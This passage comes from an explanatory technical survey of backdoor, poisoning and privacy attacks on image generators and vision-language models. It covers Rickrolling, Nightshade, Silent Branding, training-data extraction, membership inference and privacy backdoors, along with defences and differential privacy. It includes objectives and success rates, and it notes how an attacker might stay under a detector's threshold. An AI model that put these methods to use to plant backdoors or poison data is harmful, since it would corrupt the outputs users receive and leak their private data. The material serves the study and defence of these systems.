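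Some dangerous actions are harder to write rules against. Radar can't read the colour of a traffic light, so a car that accepts a false "go" needs another source for the signal's state, or has to detect the crossing traffic in time. Sudden braking is often the right response to a hazard, so a rule against it would cause accidents. Limits on a robot arm's speed and force can protect people nearby, but they wouldn't stop the arm from putting the wrong medicine in a box.

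## Backdoors and poisoned concepts in image generators

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts. A text encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the user's written prompt into vectors. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the vectors to produce an image that fits the prompt. An attacker can corrupt either part by editing its weights or by poisoning the images it learns from.

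### One altered letter

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so that a single character in the prompt could make the model draw a pop singer instead of boats on a lake. The character can be a letter from another alphabet that looks just like a Latin one, so a person reading the prompt sees nothing wrong. Emojis and whole words can also be triggers.

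As in BadVision, the attacker publishes an altered copy of a public encoder, for example under a web address that resembles the original. The character must also get into the user's prompt, and the researchers suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert it.

To plant the backdoor, they kept one copy of the encoder fixed, $E$, and trained another, $\tilde{E}$:

$$\min_{\tilde{E}}\; \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde{E}(w)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde{E}(v\oplus t)\big)$$

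The first term keeps the vectors of ordinary prompts $w$ close to their original values. The second moves the vectors of prompts $v$, which contain the trigger $t$, towards those of $y_t$, a text the attacker chooses. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, and $\beta$ was 0.1 in the main tests. The text $y_t$ can be a fixed description that replaces the whole prompt, or the user's own prompt with an added attribute, such as a black-and-white style. Training uses no images, and planting one backdoor takes less than two minutes.

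A generator has no fixed list of correct answers, so the researchers measured success and image quality in several ways. The table gives averages over five fixed target descriptions.

| Measure | Original encoder | Both terms | Second term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target text | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of ordinary prompts to their original vectors | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
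| FID (lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.54 | 155.49 |
| Accuracy at classifying photographs | 69.8% | 69.2% | 2.2% |

FID compares the statistics of 10,000 generated pictures with those of real photographs. For the last row, the researchers paired the text encoder with CLIP's image encoder and used the two as a classifier. They also used a clean CLIP model to score how well the triggered pictures matched the target text. These pictures scored 30.8, about the same as the 30.3 for pictures an unaltered generator made from the target text itself. Without the first term, the trigger works slightly better, but the encoder becomes useless for everything else.

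FID is a poor sign of tampering. When the researchers raised $\beta$ to 5, FID improved to 16.39, better than the original encoder's, but classification accuracy fell to 65.8 percent. A user who checked only image quality might prefer the altered encoder.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5. In one test, the trigger was supposed to turn a dog into a cat. GPT-4o judged whether the cat appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the image still showed.

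| Attack | What it changes | Cat appears | Rest of prompt kept | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 5 minutes |
| EvilEdit | Weights that link words to image regions | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds |
| BadT2I | Diffusion model, by fine-tuning | 40.3% | 82.2% | 4 hours |

The 5.5 percent figure is low partly because this version of Rickrolling is designed to discard the user's prompt. When the target was a black-and-white style, the attack succeeded in 96.3 percent of cases and kept 65.9 percent of the remaining content. The prompt-discarding version is the most reliable attack in the table but also the easiest to notice, because someone who asks for a dog on a beach and gets a cat with no beach will know that something is wrong.

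### How a few images corrupt a concept

An attacker who can't replace any part of the generator may still be able to put images where its developer will collect them for training. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisons single concepts, so that a model asked for a dog might draw a cat. The ordinary word "dog" is enough to set off the attack, so it needs no hidden trigger.

An attacker can poison a concept even in a training set of hundreds of millions of images, because most of what a model learns about dogs, for example, comes from the far smaller number of images whose captions mention dogs or something related. Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million images. More than 92 percent of the nouns were each linked to less than 0.04 percent of the images (240,000). "Alien" was linked to 0.0087 percent, about 52,000. The attacker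 mainly has to outweigh the images linked to the target concept and to closely related ones.

The simplest way to do so is to give pictures of cats captions about dogs, much as Carlini and Terzis did with CLIP. This took 500 to 1,000 images per concept, and a filter that compares pictures with captions caught 89 percent of them. Nightshade needs fewer images and hides the mismatch:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\max\big(\|\delta\|_{LPIPS}-p,\;0\big)$$

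Here $x_t$ is a real photograph of a dog with a correct caption, $x^a$ is a generated picture of a cat, and $F$ is the part of an open generator that turns images into vectors. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and the second term penalizes changes above the limit $p$. As in Shadowcast, a person sees a picture that fits its caption, but the model receives the vectors of something else, in this case a cat.

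The poisoned images are also unusually consistent. Real photographs of dogs vary in setting, pose and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel. Shan and colleagues chose captions closely tied to the concept and generated typical pictures of the replacement, so that every poisoned image changed the model in the same direction.

With 100 poisoned images, a CLIP classifier failed to recognize the chosen concept in 85 percent of the pictures Stable Diffusion XL made of it. The rate was 96 percent with 200 poisoned images and less than 8 percent for unpoisoned models. Unrecognized pictures counted whether or not they showed the replacement concept.

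The figure of 100 images comes from poisoning an update to a finished model, not the full dataset. Stable Diffusion XL had already learned from more than 600 million images, and the researchers trained it further on 100,000 new ones plus the poison. At the average frequency of the concepts they targeted, only about 160 of the new images would relate to any one concept. The poison therefore had few new clean images to counteract it, although it still had to override what the model already knew. The setting is realistic because developers often extend existing models this way.

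Training from scratch is probably harder to poison. In experiments with up to a few million images, the number of poisoned images needed stayed at about 2 percent of the number of clean images related to the concept. The pretrained models had been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the proportion held at that scale, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned images. For text models, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number needed was nearly constant, perhaps because no clean examples contained their trigger phrase.

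### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning one concept also damaged related ones, so a developer may not avoid the damage by rewording prompts, for example by replacing "dog" with "puppy". The table groups concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's vector space and gives the percentage of spoiled pictures for each group.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
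|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 96 | 97 |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 79 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than that of an unpoisoned model, so a single attack leaves most concepts intact. Some damage spreads through associations that this distance doesn't capture. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed pictures in the style of a well-known fantasy painter, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

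Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin the whole model. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each worsened Stable Diffusion XL's FID from 15.0 to 39.6, not far from the 49.4 of a model that outputs random noise. But those 25,000 poisoned images made up a fifth of the training data, far more than a few scattered artists could expect to contribute.

### Protection for artists

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade as a defence for people whose work AI companies use without permission. Website owners can ask these companies not to collect their images, but nothing forces the companies to comply. If enough people poison their images, ignoring such requests becomes risky, and paying for a licence may become the cheaper option. The researchers released Nightshade as a free program, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days.

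The same group had earlier released Glaze, which alters an artist's pictures so that someone who fine-tunes a model on them can't copy the artist's style. Nightshade instead damages the general model for everyone who uses it.

That breadth is one objection to it, because the people who get a cat when they ask for a dog are mostly users who had no part in collecting the data. A developer who respects artists' requests could also pick up poisoned pictures that someone else had reposted. Supporters can reply that a deterrent has to harm the developer in some way, and that developers who license their images run little risk.

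A more practical objection is that the protection may not last. Copies of a published picture keep the same alteration, while methods for removing it continue to improve. *Glaze* (2023) reported that simple smoothing didn't remove its protection. A year later, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested stronger methods, including noisy upscaling, which uses an image generator to rebuild the picture. After Glaze's developers released version 2.0, the researchers repeated part of the test with one cartoonist's work and found that the protection was no better, although the alterations were more visible.

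*GLEAN* (2024) describes a method meant to isolate the alteration and remove it directly. According to the paper, DiffPure, the cleaning method that Qi and colleagues tried on jailbreak images, had also shown promise against Glaze. Glaze's developers released version 2.1 in response, which they said was more resistant to such methods.

These results concern Glaze and don't establish how well the same methods would work on Nightshade. A later system, LightShed, works on both. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses the content of a picture to expose the alteration, then estimates the alteration and subtracts it. It also scores how likely the picture is to have been altered.

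Detection alone wouldn't defeat Nightshade's purpose. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who finds and discards the altered pictures has done what the artist wanted. Subtracting the alterations is the greater threat, because the developer can then train on the pictures.

### A logo nobody asked for

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, made generators add a company's logo to pictures without any trigger. The attack works because a model learns to reproduce things that recur in its training pictures, even if the captions never mention them. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that left it out. The toy then appeared in every picture the model generated, including a campfire scene.

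The attack uses image-editing models to blend a logo into existing pictures where it looks natural, such as on a backpack, and leaves the captions unchanged. In the imagined scenario, a company uploads the altered pictures to a site where people share training data. The table gives the percentage of newly generated pictures that contained the logo after a user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on either of two collections.

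| Share of training pictures with the logo | 3,000 varied pictures | 78 tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| 100% | 45.0 | 39.7 |

A program detected the logos, and human checkers agreed with 85 percent of its positive results, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the newer FLUX, probably because the logo is ordinary picture content that doesn't have to be optimized against a particular model. For the same reason, filters that remove faint adversarial patterns should do little to stop it.

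The attack poisons a much larger share of the data than other poisoning attacks do. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could poison that much of it, but a stranger who slips a few pictures into a large dataset couldn't. The attack needs less poisoned data when its target is narrower. When the researchers added the logo only to pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the data put the logo on 48.5 percent of the backpacks the model generated.

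The fine-tuned model followed prompts about as well as one trained on clean pictures, so its user would have little reason to suspect it. People and GPT-4o also rarely flagged the poisoned training pictures as manipulated. But an advertiser needs the logo to be visible enough to influence people. The people who confirmed the logos in the generated pictures had a copy to compare with, and the study didn't measure whether ordinary viewers notice the logo or come to like the brand. Models trained on the poisoned model's pictures also drew the logo, so it could spread to people who never used the original dataset.

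### Who needs what, and who gets hurt

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What sets it off | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | The text encoder, and a way to get the trigger into prompts | A hidden character | The user, and anyone who sees the unwanted picture |
| Nightshade | About 100 images per concept in a model update | An ordinary word | The developer, and users who ask for that concept or a related one |
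| Silent Branding | A large share of a fine-tuning dataset | Any prompt | The user, who spreads an advertisement unknowingly, and the people who see it |

Rickrolling gives the attacker the most precise control but requires the victim to install a tampered file. Nightshade requires the least access but is the hardest to target, because whoever posts the images can't choose which developer collects them. Silent Branding is the most likely to go unnoticed for long, since a picture with a logo on a backpack still shows what the user asked for. Jang and colleagues warn that the same method could insert a hate symbol, but users would probably notice that much sooner.

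### Finding and removing a backdoor

Most defences for diffusion models look for triggers in prompts. A company can scan prompts for characters from unexpected alphabets. This would stop the lookalike letters in Rickrolling but not a trigger made of ordinary words. The company can also change the prompt before the generator receives it, by swapping in synonyms, translating it or altering a few letters. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that backdoors often survive simple synonyms but weaken when the prompt is long and detailed, so it rewrites prompts to be longer and more detailed.

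Other methods examine the generator while it works. T2IShield uses attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. In a normal prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps, but when a trigger takes over the whole picture, the maps of all the words start to look alike. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly with an attack that always produces one fixed picture, but not with EvilEdit, which replaces a single object and leaves the other words working normally. A detector that looks for similar maps would therefore tend to miss subtler backdoors like EvilEdit.

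Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, try to avoid depending on one sign. They summarize the generator's internal state at each step as a vector $r_t$ and train a small model on harmless prompts to predict the next one, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The error is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|r_{t+1}-\hat{r}_{t+1}\big\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. The method averages this error over short stretches of the process and flags a prompt if the highest average is well above the usual level. To locate the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with one that carries little meaning and checks whether the error falls.

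The paper's analysis also implies a limit. If the prediction error is at most $\eta$ on normal prompts and a backdoor shifts a step by $\|\delta\|$, the error on a triggered prompt is at least $\|\delta\|-\eta$. The two error ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if $\|\delta\|$ is greater than $2\eta$, so an attacker could try to keep the shift smaller than that.

Rickrolling should be a hard case for this method, because the diffusion model is unaltered and generates images from the corrupted encoder's output. Li and colleagues include it among the attacks they test and report effective detection across a varied set. The defender needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have. UFID, an older method, doesn't need this access because it compares only the finished pictures. *PEPPER* criticizes UFID for discarding the affected model without restoring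 the picture the user wanted.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) detects triggered prompts by changing the strength of the link between words and picture, since the generator responds to this change differently for normal and triggered prompts. According to the paper, recent backdoors have become stealthier, so defences that work on the attacks of 2022 to 2024 may not work on newer ones.

T2IShield is also designed to remove the backdoor by locating the trigger and weakening its effect, but according to *PEPPER*, this destroys part of the prompt's meaning and produces irrelevant pictures. For Rickrolling, replacing the encoder with the original publisher's copy is simpler and removes the backdoor completely.

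These prompt detectors aren't suited to Nightshade or Silent Branding, because neither attack has a trigger that separates normal prompts from suspicious ones. The developer has to check the training data instead. Shan and colleagues found that the filter that had caught 89 percent of the crude poisoned images caught only 47 percent of Nightshade's, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing every caption with an automatic one didn't help much either, because the captioning model usually recognized the dog and wrote "dog", which is the caption the attack needs.

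They suggest that a filter adapted to how the generator represents images might work better, because it would detect the cat. Once the model has learned the poison, further training on clean data removes it only slowly. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84 percent of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones, so returning to an earlier version may again be the best option.

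Checking pictures one at a time also fails against Silent Branding, because each picture looks normal. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could spot the repeated logo when they showed it several pictures together. This kind of check is practical for someone who fine-tunes a model on 3,000 pictures, but much less practical for a developer with hundreds of millions.

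## Extracting private data, and how privacy attacks differ

An attacker can also extract training pictures from an image generator without tampering with anything. If the generator has memorized a training picture, it may reproduce that picture for anyone who types the right words. This is a privacy attack, because the attacker wants to learn something secret and doesn't need to change what the model does. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered 94 training pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 this way, most of them photographs of recognizable people.

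### Captions that keep giving the same picture

The researchers started with the captions of the 350,000 training images that had the most near-copies in the training set. To find near-copies among 160 million images, they compared CLIP vectors, which are much shorter than the images. They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in all.

Each of the 500 images starts from different random noise, so an ordinary caption gives a different picture every time. If many come out nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing something it has stored. The researchers therefore looked for groups of at least ten images that closely matched each other, which requires only the generator's outputs. Comparing whole pictures gave false matches when, for example, many images had the same grey background, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and judged two images by the pair of tiles that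 differed most.

They checked the candidates against the training set and counted a picture as extracted if its distance from a training picture was at most 0.15:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two pictures and $d$ is the number of pixel values in each. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The count of 94 comes from this rule. The paper gives a total of 109 after adding pictures identified by eye, but it puts the number added at 13, which would make 107.

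The attack succeeded on 94 of 350,000 captions, or about one in 3,700, and these were the captions most likely to work. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to get a copy by accident. But an attacker can discard the failures, and the test for matching groups picked out 50 memorized pictures with no false alarms.

The attacker has to know or guess a suitable caption, which can be easy for a photograph of a named person. In the paper's opening example, a public figure's name was enough to reproduce her portrait, although the original caption was longer.

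### The role of duplicates

Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. A hundred copies is still less than one in a million of the training pictures. Silent Branding, the logo attack, depends on a similar tendency of models to reproduce what is repeated in their training data.

The researchers chose captions with many duplicates, so this result doesn't show that a picture is safe if it appears only once. They tested that separately by trying to extract outliers, pictures whose CLIP vectors are far from those of other pictures. They recovered none of the 10,000 outliers they tried on Stable Diffusion, but three of the 500 they tried on Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public. Each of those three appeared only once in the training data.

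Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures the researchers tried. They compare this with Stable Diffusion's much lower rate, but the comparison is unfair because many of the 350,000 captions they used for Stable Diffusion had far fewer duplicates. The outlier test is better evidence that Imagen memorized more. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

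The researchers studied the causes more closely on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. About a million generated images contained copies of 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5 percent of the collection. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates and training again reduced that number only modestly, to 986. They expected removing duplicates to help large models more, because extraction from Stable Diffusion was much more closely tied to duplication.

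Diffusion models also leaked more training pictures than GANs, an older kind of generator. In a comparison of publicly released models with equal image quality, the best diffusion model reproduced 301 training pictures and the best GAN reproduced 150. This is probably because a diffusion model learns by reconstructing training pictures from noisy copies, while a GAN's generator never receives the training pictures and only gets feedback from a second network that compares its images with real ones.

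### Later generators

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, using several orders of magnitude fewer runs of the network than an earlier attack. He also found partial copies, which he calls "template verbatims". Most of the training picture comes back intact but part of it varies, so an ordinary comparison can miss the match.

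These partial copies appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. For example, a furniture shop might publish the same photograph of a sofa in twenty fabrics. A duplicate filter could keep all twenty because the fabrics differ, and the model could still learn the photograph they share.

Most of these attacks need outside information. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) still treats the 2023 method as the standard and notes that earlier attacks relied on captions, access to the training set or several separately trained models. But captions aren't always necessary. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes SIDE, a method for extracting pictures from generators that take no prompt. SIDE trains a classifier on the generator's own outputs and uses the classifier to guide the extraction.

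None of these results gives a leak rate for a commercial generator in 2026. Outsiders would struggle to measure one because they need the training set to confirm that an image is a copy. They could look for captions that repeatedly produce the same picture and search the web for the original, but that would reveal individual leaks without showing how many others exist. Better removal of duplicates should have reduced copying since 2023, but larger models may have increased it.

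### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

Membership inference is a weaker attack, in which the attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's scan was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Photographers can use the same method to check whether a company trained on their work.

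On a diffusion model, the attack can use the same loss that the developer minimized in training:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,t,\varepsilon)=\big\|\varepsilon-f_\theta\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ determines how much of the picture remains visible at step $t$. The model $f_\theta$ predicts the added noise. Its predictions tend to be more accurate for pictures it trained on, so a low loss suggests that the picture was in the training set.

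Some pictures, such as a plain blue sky, have a low loss whether or not a model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues therefore trained additional CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data and recorded each picture's loss when it was in the training half and when it wasn't. They then judged which group of losses the target model's loss on that picture resembled more. This identified 71 percent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The share identified rose from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent as the model's image quality improved during training.

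Training so many comparison models is impractical for a large VLM. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed a method that needs only the probabilities the VLM assigns to possible next words. They ask the model to describe the picture and measure its uncertainty at each position with the Rényi entropy:

$$H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\,\alpha}$$

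Here $p_j$ is the probability of word $j$, and $\alpha$ controls how heavily the most likely words count. The entropy is low when the model is confident. The attack averages the entropy over the positions where the model is least certain and treats a low average as a sign that the picture was in the training set.

The usual measure of such an attack is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training picture above a random picture from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On photographs, the best versions of the method reached 0.743 on LLaVA and 0.795 on MiniGPT-4. Li and colleagues report 0.815 on GPT-4.

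### Test pictures that give the answer away

These scores depend on how the researchers chose the pictures. Their training pictures came from MS COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs, and their outside pictures were uploaded to Flickr from 2024 onwards. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that COCO's photographs date from before 2014. An attack could therefore score well by distinguishing older photographs from newer ones.

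To test this, they trained a small image classifier on 300 of the pictures, without access to a VLM. It separated the remaining pictures with an AUC of 0.991, higher than any membership attack they ran on the same test. In a second test set from Li and colleagues, where the outside pictures came from the image generator DALL-E, the classifier reached 0.874, and a simpler one that measured only coarse and fine patterns reached 0.996.

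Zhu and colleagues also built a test in which every picture had been in the training data, but they labeled half of them "outside". Li's method still separated the halves with an AUC of 0.848 on LLaVA-1.5, even though the halves did not differ in membership. When both groups came from random splits of COCO, none of the attacks exceeded 0.6 on any of four families of VLMs. Classifiers with access to the models' internal vectors mostly stayed below 0.65.

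Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, reached a similar result with a VLM they trained on public data, so they knew exactly which pictures it had used. They matched 3,000 training pictures with 3,000 similar outside pictures and tested ten attacks, whose AUCs ranged from 0.407 to 0.527. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of the outside pictures, the best attack found 7.8 percent of the training pictures, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

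Together, these studies show that the earlier scores greatly overstated how much VLMs reveal about individual training pictures. VLMs may still reveal some information, because Miyamoto and colleagues tested one model and note that most current attacks are adapted from methods for text models. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't have the same flaw, because the researchers split that data at random. But the models went through that small dataset many times, which makes memorization much more likely than a single pass through a huge one.

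The GPT-4 score is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which pictures it used to train the model. Li and colleagues knew about the general problem and also created synthetic pictures that other researchers can split at random and use to fine-tune a model.

Zhu and colleagues name three situations in which membership inference becomes feasible: when a developer fine-tunes on the same data several times, when the attacker has the original training text, and when the attacker tests a set of pictures. Testing a set helps because averaging the scores reduces noise. If individual scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ independent scores has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so a difference too small to detect in one picture can be detectable across a set.

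*Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets and measures how the model's answers change with temperature, the setting that controls randomness. It reports an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA with sets of only five pictures. This method could help a photographer with a large portfolio more than someone worried about a single photograph. The photographer would still need comparison pictures of the same kind and age, or the old problem would return.

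### Personal facts in an ordinary photograph

A VLM can also reveal private facts about a person from a picture it has never received. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, gave seven VLMs photographs that people had posted online and asked for details about the person behind each account, such as where they lived or how much they earned. The models relied on clues other than direct depictions of people. The best model answered correctly in up to 77.6 percent of cases, and more capable models generally did better.

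In this attack, the model works as intended, and no one has altered it or the picture. The attack succeeds when the model's answer is correct. Recognizing a city from its street furniture is as useful to a stalker as to a traveller who has forgotten where a holiday photograph was taken.

A developer can train the model to refuse such questions, and an attacker would then need a jailbreak or a more innocent wording. But refusals can't cover every question about a building or a road sign. The person who posts the photograph can remove the clue only if they notice it.

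### How the three kinds of attack differ

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats compromising privacy as a separate attacker objective from making a model give wrong outputs. The table compares privacy attacks with the attacks from earlier sections.

| | Adversarial examples | Backdoors and poisoning | Privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | An input, such as a picture or part of a scene | Training data, the training process or the weights | Often only the questions put to the model |
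| When | After training, while the model is in use | Before or during training | Usually after training |
| What the attacker gains | A wrong or chosen output | Chosen behaviour when a trigger appears, or a lasting false association | A training picture, knowledge of what was in the training data, or a fact about a person |
| How researchers measure success | Share of altered inputs that have the intended effect | Success with the trigger, and normal behaviour without it | Confirmed copies, members found at a fixed rate of false alarms, or correct guesses about people |
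| Main defences | Robust training, cleaning inputs, limits on actions | Filtering data, checking the source of weights, returning to a clean copy | Removing duplicates, differential privacy, removing clues from photographs |

The columns can overlap. Bailey's email attack, for example, leaked private information by changing the model's behaviour.

A developer can't detect most privacy attacks by checking whether answers are correct. For example, an image generator that reproduces a portrait from its training data when given the sitter's name has followed the prompt correctly while leaking private data. Success rates aren't comparable across the columns either. An adversarial image that works 5 percent of the time is usually a weak attack, but a method that recovers 5 percent of a hospital's scans would cause a serious breach.

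### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. A training method $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget for pixels, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. When $\epsilon$ is small, training without your photograph would have been about equally likely to produce the same model.

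This directly limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags a share $F$ of pictures from outside the training set, it can find at most a share $e^{\epsilon}F+\delta$ of the training pictures. With $\epsilon=1$ and 1 percent false alarms, the limit is about 2.7 percent. The attack that found 71 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures at the same false alarm rate could not do so against a model trained with $\epsilon$ below about 4.2.

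Developers usually enforce the guarantee by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise during training. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their CIFAR-10 models, and training failed even with $\epsilon$ at about 50, a value at which the formula would permit a nearly perfect attack anyway. Training also failed when they used only the limit or only the noise. They do cite other researchers who trained small diffusion models privately without much loss of quality.

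Duplicates weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. If a photograph appears $k$ times in the dataset, its privacy budget is $k\epsilon$, so 100 copies turn a strict budget of 0.1 into a loose one of 10. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still have reason to remove duplicates.

A less demanding option is to measure the leak. The developer adds artificial pictures called canaries to the training data, keeps similar ones out, and checks whether the trained model treats the two groups differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, some canaries reached the maximum score on this test after appearing only twice. The test can reveal that a training method leaks data, but it can't guarantee that any particular photograph is safe.

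Differential privacy concerns the difference between models trained on different datasets, so it doesn't stop adversarial images. An adversarial image exploits the difference between one model's answers to two inputs, which can be large however the developer trained the model. A network that learned nothing from its data would be perfectly private, but a faint change to a picture could still alter its output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied the same mathematics to pixels instead of training examples. Their method gives a guarantee against small changes to a picture, but it doesn't protect the training data.

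The usual guarantee gives some protection against poisoning, since a poisoned example is also a training example. The guarantee weakens as the attacker adds more poisoned examples, just as it does with duplicates. With 250 poisoned examples, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly's text models, the budget would be 250 times as large as for one.

Robust training doesn't ensure privacy. A program could store every training photograph and label a new picture by finding the most similar stored one. If the categories are far enough apart, small changes to a picture will never alter its label, so the program is robust. But anyone who can open its files can see all the photographs.

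Robust training can make leaks worse. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs were more exposed to membership inference than ordinary ones. This is plausibly because such training makes the model give the right answer for a region around each training picture, which increases that picture's influence on the weights.

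### Weights that collect private data

Some attacks combine a backdoor with a privacy attack. In *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) imagine an attacker who publishes an altered model and waits for someone to fine-tune it on private data. The altered weights then store individual training examples.

The method relies on how gradient descent changes a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\, w\cdot x+b)$ for an input $x$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $w\cdot x+b$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a training step on this one example changes the neuron's weights by

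$$\Delta w=-\eta\, g\, x,\qquad \Delta b=-\eta\, g$$

Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives $x$ exactly. In an ordinary network, many examples change the same neuron, so their updates mix. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that each trap responds to very few inputs and stops responding after the first update. Later training therefore doesn't overwrite the stored example. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can compare them with the originals and recover the input. Feng and Tramèr also built such traps for transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image models.

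*Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that aims to reveal only whether particular examples were in the fine-tuning data. The attacker has a list of candidate examples and alters the pre-trained model so that its loss on them is abnormal. With CLIP, for example, the loss can start out unusually high. It then falls sharply on any candidate the victim fine-tunes on and stays high on the rest. The attacker needs access only to the fine-tuned model's outputs, not its weights.

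These attacks use backdoor methods to compromise privacy. They stretch the usual definition of a backdoor, since nobody has to show the model a trigger. The victim sets off the attack by fine-tuning the model, and the finished model can behave normally on every input. A detector that searches for inputs that produce strange outputs could therefore miss these attacks.

As with BadVision, checking the model's hash against the original publisher's copy prevents the attack if the publisher is honest. Differentially private fine-tuning also helps, because its guarantee holds whatever weights the developer starts from. But Feng and Tramèr found that an altered model can leak almost as much as the guarantee allows. Some developers choose a large $\epsilon$ because known attacks make ordinary models leak much less than the theoretical limit, but they can't rely on that gap with an untrusted model.

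### Poisoned photographs that protect their owners

Poisoning can also protect privacy. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who collects someone's photographs from social media, fine-tunes a VLM on them with captions that give the person's name, possessions or relationships, and publishes the model. Anyone can then upload another photograph of that person and ask who it is. The "DP" stands for dataset protection and data poisoning, not differential privacy.

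To prevent this, the owner alters each photograph before posting it, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In simplified form, the objective is:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}}\; e^{\,\alpha\cos(z',\,z)}\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\cos(z',\,-z)+1}{2}$$

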